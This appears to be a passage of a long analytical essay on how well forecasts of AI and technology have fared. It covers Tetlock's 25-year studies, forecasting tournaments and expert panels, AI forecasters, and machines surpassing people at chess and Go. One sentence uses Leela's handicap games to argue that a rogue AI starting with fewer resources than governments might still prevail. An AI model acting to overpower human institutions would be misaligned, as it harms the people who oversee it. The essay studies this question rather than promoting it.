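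Armstrong and Sotala suggested that predicted dates for AI might be less reliable than most forecasts because people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning work that mostly takes time and money, but much worse at predicting insight. Project managers can estimate when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. A forecaster who derives a date from computing power is treating AI as grind, and needs to show that it requires no new insight. The distinction fits Kahn and Wiener's list fairly well. Decades of steady engineering produced better business computers, but nobody knew how to make a person hibernate.

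In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from five case studies that experts are generally overconfident. Five famous predictions are too few to support this conclusion, particularly since bold predictions are more likely to become famous.

### Why most of the record is hard to learn from

In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead tend to be, but he reports that he could learn little of value from past forecasting exercises.

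The most serious problem is that forecasters rarely stated probabilities. Most didn't indicate their confidence at all, or used vague words such as "likely", so nobody can measure their calibration. The case against Kahn and Wiener therefore depends on interpreting two sentences in their book.

Many forecasts are also too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet met the condition well before 1991, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources Mullins found counted only people aged 15 and over, and the two sources' figures differed substantially.

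It is usually impossible to tell how hard the forecasters' questions were. Someone who predicts that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years will be right without showing any skill. A fair test needs a baseline, such as the guesses of educated non-experts or a simple extension of the past trend, but past studies seldom recorded one. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since usually nobody had a definite plan to check their answers.

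Forecasters who stated probabilities have mostly forecast only months ahead. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at choosing the more likely outcome. Superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, did substantially better and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser observes that this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the project did not test that.

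### Twenty-five-year forecasts with probabilities

Tetlock once doubted that anyone could do much better over long periods. In 2015 he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". But he had collected 25-year probability forecasts for an earlier study, and by 2022 they could all be scored. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

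Tetlock and his colleagues collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups considered about twenty countries that might plausibly acquire nuclear weapons. They gave the probability that each country would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered forty questions about whether a region would successfully secede or a border between two countries would change. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy.

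Fifteen of the forecasters counted as experts on nuclear weapons and nine as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists, including specialists in other subjects. The results over 25 years were:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average forecast where change came | 72% | 37% |
| Experts' average forecast where it did not | 9% | 14% |
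| Non-experts' average forecast where change came | 52% | 41% |
| Non-experts' average forecast where it did not | 13% | 14% |
| Experts' Brier score | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts' Brier score | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score for always giving the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score for always saying "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The experts and the generalists both beat the base rate, even though it was calculated with hindsight. Nobody in 1997 could have known that 23% of the border cases would change. On nuclear weapons, the experts did clearly better than the generalists. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew with the length of the forecast two and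 a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that the two subjects may differ because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains when countries break up.

The forecasters were not badly overconfident. Across all periods combined, the calibration part of the Brier score was 0.002 or 0.003 for every group, which corresponds to a typical gap of about five percentage points between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The clearest sign of overconfidence is in the non-experts' nuclear forecasts above 50%. The scale went up in steps of 10%, so these forecasts were all at least 60%, and a calibrated forecaster should be wrong on no more than 40% of them. The non-experts were wrong on 45%, and the experts on 23% of theirs. The non-experts made only 83 such forecasts, so the excess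 could easily be bad luck.

The forecasters also erred in different directions on different topics. Over 25 years, they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about six percentage points on average and underestimated changes to borders by about three. (Tetlock and his colleagues call the second error statistically insignificant, although their 95% interval for all forecasters runs from one to five points, which excludes zero.) The researchers had suspected that experts would exaggerate the dangers they study, but the nuclear experts overestimated proliferation less than the generalists did.

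This is the best evidence about calibration over such a long period, but it is weak. Tetlock and his colleagues admit that the samples were small, that their measure of expertise was crude and that the forecasters had to hurry, spending about a minute on each country. The probability scale was too coarse for rare events because forecasters had to choose between 0 and 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all answers, and the researchers counted each as 1% to avoid infinite logarithmic scores. Critics can also say that the period was unusually calm and the questions unusually easy.

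The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, two of which, Pakistan and North Korea, count twice because both groups of forecasters considered them. Tetlock and his colleagues compared experts with non-experts across 126 combinations of country and period. But a forecaster who was right about Pakistan over ten years was probably right about it over 25 as well, so these comparisons are weaker evidence for expertise than 126 independent ones would be.

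The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, nuclear experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used such a weapon, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 over the two periods against 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and his colleagues warn that one unexpected catastrophe can ruin even the best record if the experts considered it less likely than everyone else did.

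### How a small yearly risk adds up

Long-range forecasters can also go wrong in turning a yearly chance into a chance over a longer period. Tetlock and his colleagues take a 1% risk of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, while those who start from the yearly figure and barely adjust it may say something close to 1%.

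The forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, and their answers were closer to the compounding formula than to simple addition. But most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their figures too little. The formula turns 10% in five years into 19% in ten and 41% in 25. The same mistake about an invention would make a forecaster expect it too late. A technology with a 3% chance of arriving each year has a 26% chance of arriving within ten years and a 78% chance of arriving within fifty.

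The forecasts of nuclear war show how much this can matter. The experts' average of 5% for ten years compounds to 40% over a century, the same as their average forecast for the century. The others' 13% compounds to 75%, but they forecast 42%.

However, the formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known, and forecasters seldom know it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of war is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Her average is still 1%, but the chance of war over a century is 10% in the first case and 85% in the second, so she should say 47% instead of 63%. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree has the same effect, which may explain part of the gap between 42% and 75%. A forecaster who raises her probability more slowly than the formula may therefore be correctly accounting for her uncertainty about the yearly risk.

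## How forecasts of AI progress have fared since 2022

Tetlock had to wait 25 years to score his forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit where he is chief scientist, tried to get answers sooner. It asked the same people about the next few years and the rest of the century, hoping that their accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

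### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that a general outlook accounted for some of the disagreement.

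Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Some later blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The gap between the groups may partly reflect who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts had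 already thought carefully about the risk and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The tournament had not tested this.

### Thirty-eight answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI's results on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

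| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1.

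But the results were far from independent. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models then improved much faster than most people had expected, which raised all four scores. If the four results always occurred together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio lies between that figure and the one that assumes independence, probably nearer the lower figure. The four results are therefore closer to one surprise than to four, so although they are good evidence that these forecasters underestimated AI progress in this period, they are weak evidence that they usually do.

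The superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

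So neither group consistently expected technology to arrive later than it did. But on both subjects the superforecasters predicted less change than the experts, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Beating a straight line

The participants easily outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median beat the prediction of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

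This result supports the trend forecasters up to a point. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Over a few years, a simple method is hard to beat on such questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warned that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who always says 0% will usually be ahead of one who always says 2% for decades. If the catastrophe first strikes in the fiftieth year, she will have been ahead for 49 years but will end with the worse total Brier score, 1.00 against 0.98.

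Sempere also suggested that good forecasters may have adapted to a period of relative technological stagnation, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. That would explain why the superforecasters leaned towards predicting less change. It would also mean that their record before 2022 is a poor guide to how they would do in a period of rapid change.

Short-range accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk, so the results cannot be used to decide whom to believe about the year 2100. One reason may be that the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 short-range indicators. People who make similar forecasts get similar accuracy scores even if they disagree about extinction, so these questions could hardly have revealed a link.

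Some of the questions that close in 2030 should distinguish better between forecasters. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, their logarithmic scores will be 4.6 and 2.4.

### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, so they knew much less than the 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI, around the start of 2025. These respondents forecast what would happen by the end of that year, and Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and they were not a typical group. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better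 and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The last column of the table below shows the share of respondents' 80% confidence ranges that contained the result.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
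| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its review, so the share of ranges in that row may refer to the older figure.)

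These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than those of 2022. They overestimated one result and greatly underestimated another, and three more results were above the median forecast by varying amounts. The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

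The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and the companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they still expected it to earn much less than it did. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

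Forecasters had a mixed record at predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, which gave the median forecasts a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% each time.

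On average across the seven questions, about 77% of these forecasters' 80% ranges contained the result, which is close to what calibration requires. This is limited evidence that they were well calibrated, because only about a third of the respondents gave ranges, and seven questions provide only seven tests, however many people answer them. If everyone had given identical ranges, the share containing the result would have been either 0% or 100% on each question. The shares do show where the ranges were too narrow or badly placed, most notably on revenue.

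As in the 2022 tournament, the short-range results did not settle the longer-range disagreement. Respondents who expected all-capable machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected the machines later. A forecaster who thinks the benchmarks leave out much of what matters can predict rapidly rising scores and still expect such machines to be decades away.

### An expert panel and its date for AGI

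Volunteers from a newsletter may differ from experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to follow a steadier group. Roughly every month, LEAP surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI from the panel's eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, an AI system on sale to businesses would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel would also have to agree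 that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The "if" is easy to overlook. Someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065.

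If AGI arrives this century, the middle half of the typical panellist's possible dates for it spans 26 years. That range is wider than those of many earlier forecasters and allows for both fast and slow progress. But if the typical panellist tends to guess too early or too late, the whole range may be too early or too late as well.

Some evidence suggests that the panel did lean towards slow progress. In mid-2025, the panellists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months later they answered again. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' ratings barely changed, but about 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

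A single shift is not a fault, but good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will revise. A forecaster who expects next year's news to make her more impressed with AI should already be more impressed. Repeated rises in the panel's averages over several waves would be a much stronger sign of directional bias than one rise over nine months.

Forecasts of METR's time horizons could be checked sooner. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task that any AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths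 of the increase that the median expert had predicted by the end of the year.

In the survey's fourth wave, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The jump was less dramatic than it looked, but the forecast was still far too low.

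Later waves covered consequences and did not update the AGI date. In the ninth, in May and June 2026, experts gave the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. A bias about pace would therefore also bias estimates of risk. An expert with these views who moved 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise her estimate of the risk by 1.6 points. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth wave, in June and July, experts expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year by 2050, from about 2% now.

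### How forecasts for 2026 are turning out

Todd (2026), one of the panellists, compared his own and other people's forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded in October that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

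Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he expected faster progress than most of the panel. Even so, he forecast that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was at 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores. On a test where progress is exponential at that stage, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

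Most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by then, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

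Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he has an interest in showing that AI is moving fast. The timing is also a problem, because in October a forecast for the end of December can already have proved too low but cannot yet have proved too high. Armstrong and Sotala's collection had the opposite problem, since by 2012 only the forecasts that expected AI too early could have failed. The panel's forecast of time horizons has the same problem as the forecasts Todd reviewed. The forecasts for the end of 2025 do not, and on the whole they also underestimated progress.

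The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, though the Clay institute has yet to recognise it.

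The panel's forecasts may nevertheless score well. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, which it cannot do until two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because he had noticed this rule, and 40% for 2030. In the one earlier case, recognition took seven years. If it takes that long again, the answer for 2030 will also be "no", even if AI has solved a problem by then, and forecasters who thought AI was nowhere near doing so will get excellent scores.

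The same can happen with questions about policy. The ninth wave asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Precise wording makes a forecast possible to score, but the event as worded may differ from what people wanted to know about.

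### AI systems as forecasters

If people keep underestimating AI, AI systems might forecast better than people do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

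In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On the market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no identified system had done before.

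The accuracy of Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. The data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a small advantage for either side.

The comparison had been in dispute for months. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to how people were reading ForecastBench. The superforecasters had answered a single set of questions in 2024, while AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern subjects rich in data, where quick access to information helps more than judgement. Developers also enter many systems, so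 one may win by luck. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, there would be a 64% chance that at least one won.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these objections are sound, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also argued that superforecasters were far ahead on the market questions, with an error score of 0.40 against 0.59 for the best AI, but that lead disappeared within months. The superforecasters on the expert panel had given a median date of 2028 for AI beating the benchmark, and the experts had given 2030.

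Metaculus runs a contest in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so the AI systems aren't compared with old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest gap could easily be luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that they could not compete.

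AI systems are therefore probably about as good as the best people at ordinary questions, but most of these close within months, while long-range technology forecasts look decades ahead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, in a test about a year earlier. Many long-range questions have this form, including the panel's questions about slow and rapid progress. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

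### Forecasting scientific discoveries

Predicting discoveries may be harder for AI than predicting elections or share prices. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They focused mainly on advances that came after a model's training data ended, so that the answers could not be in that data.

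The models were good at predicting how an advance would be made. Given four possible methods, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

The models were also overconfident about whether anyone would do something. On average, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points, compared with about five points for Tetlock's long-range forecasters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much better calibrated on questions about how it would be done, where the gap was only two or three points.

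When asked for dates, all six models tended to predict ones that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would come in November 2029, but researchers published it in December 2025. Part of this bias comes from the design of the test. Every advance with a date had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its forecasts could be at most about seven months too early but many years too late. Even a sensible forecaster who allowed for long delays would look late on a list of advances that had all already happened. The models' overconfidence is harder to attribute to the test's design, because the questions that measured it included altered claims that had not come true.

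Wu and colleagues found that people correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, while GPT-4o, given the same evidence, was right 52.5% of the time. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the questions covered only AI research. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but may have partly remembered others. None of the six models was a specialised forecasting system like Cassi's, so the results may understate what the best AI forecasters can now do.

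Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and specialised AI systems, have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he spoke to see no real anomaly. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. Someone who consults an AI forecaster to correct her own tendency to expect AI advances too late may therefore get a forecast with the same bias.

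## What happened when machines surpassed people at chess, Go and mathematics

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, but machines have already surpassed people at chess, Go and, this year, solving open problems in mathematics. Before each change, a forecaster could have tried to predict whether, when and how machines would surpass people, and what would happen to the best human players and mathematicians.

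It was hard to predict when machines would surpass people. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997. Progress in Go was faster than expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that computers needed another ten years to beat top professionals, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did so within two.

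### Chess with a piece missing

Once engines had passed the best players, the winner became very easy to predict. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, matches between humans and engines on equal terms have been too one-sided to be interesting for more than twenty years. The grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of the project's engine, Leela, running on a single graphics card, according to the chess website Lichess. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of 400 rating points, and engines have improved a great deal since.

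The engine now starts without one of its pieces to make the games competitive. In 2008 an engine called Rybka gave up a knight against a FIDE Master, a player two titles below grandmaster, and lost all four games. Leela has done much better with a version its developers trained for these odds games. Leela Chess Zero (2024) reports that this version, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman heavily. It later played the grandmasters Awonder Liang and Hikaru Nakamura, and played 31 games against players at a tournament in Jerusalem.

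| Opponent | Missing piece | Time per player | Leela won | Drew | Lost | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 | 83% |
| Liang, fast games | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 6 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Liang, slower games | Knight | Longer | 0 | 3 | 1 | 38% |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7 | 5 | 2 | 68% |
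| Jerusalem players | Rook | Fast | 18 | 8 | 5 | 71% |

The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2166. Playing without a rook, Leela scored 71% against them, which corresponds to a lead of about 155 points and so a rating of about 2321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) notes that this is about the standard of a FIDE Master.

Every move Leela can make in these games loses against perfect play, so it doesn't win by finding the best move in the usual sense. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating and maintaining tension matters much more, even if Leela has to sacrifice another pawn or two. In another series of games, Leela started without its queen and its opponents without a knight. Leela Chess Zero (2026) reports that Leela often played for blocked positions where people struggled to make progress, and that beating it took more than 70 moves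 on average.

Leela scored 80% against Liang in the fast games but only 38% in the slower ones, although there were just four of these. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, a post on Leela's results, explains that extra time helps the weaker player more, because he already has a winning position and needs the time to avoid spoiling it.

Strong players have misjudged how large a handicap Leela could overcome. Nakamura had lost a fast match 14–2 when Leela started without a knight. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura expected a rook handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose again. By the Elo formula, Leela performed about 210 points worse with the larger handicap, though it was also running on better hardware. In early 2025 an international master gave Leela very slim chances of winning even one slow game against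 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and within days it had won one. Other predictions were more accurate. lkaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, thought a close match likely, and the slower games were close.

Odds games show that enough extra ability can outweigh a handicap that would decide any game between equals. This partly answers Lee's objection that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments. But the result depends on the size of the handicap and how long the weaker side has to think, so a forecaster needs to know both to safely predict that the better player will win.

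### Teams of people and computers

Kasparov reacted to the rise of chess engines by proposing that people play alongside them. In 1998 he played a match in which both grandmasters could consult a computer, and in 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than a player's strength.

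For some years, teams of humans and chess engines played better than engines alone, and many people took this as a forecast for work in general. In 2013 Tyler Cowen used such teams as a model of how people would earn a living alongside intelligent machines. But as the engines improved, the human partner had less to add. Nearly all top games in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, now end in draws. People were wrong to expect the teams' advantage to last when only the engines were improving.

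People still play chess and want to watch other people play it. Players use engines to prepare, and tournaments have to guard against cheating. By 2022 Chess.com, the largest chess website, had over a hundred million registered members, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. Nobody could have predicted that growth in 1997 from Deep Blue's strength.

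### AlphaGo and the players who studied it

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. A spectator who gave the move that probability would have a logarithmic score of 9.2 for it, even if she had correctly predicted the winner.

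Lee also surprised AlphaGo. In the fourth game, he played a move that the program had rated about as unlikely, and it replied badly and lost. Vingean uncertainty describes a weaker mind trying to predict a stronger one, but a stronger player can also fail to foresee a weaker player's best move.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Human moves improved after AI overtook people. Players also more often chose moves that nobody had tried in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

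Part of the improvement may be imitation. Professionals now train with programs like the one used to score their play, so someone who only memorised a program's most common openings would score better. The timing is also only circumstantial evidence that AI caused the change. Still, the rise after 2016 makes it unlikely that AI stopped professionals from trying new ideas. AI did take away the point of competing for some players. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was something he could not defeat.

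### The weak program that beat KataGo

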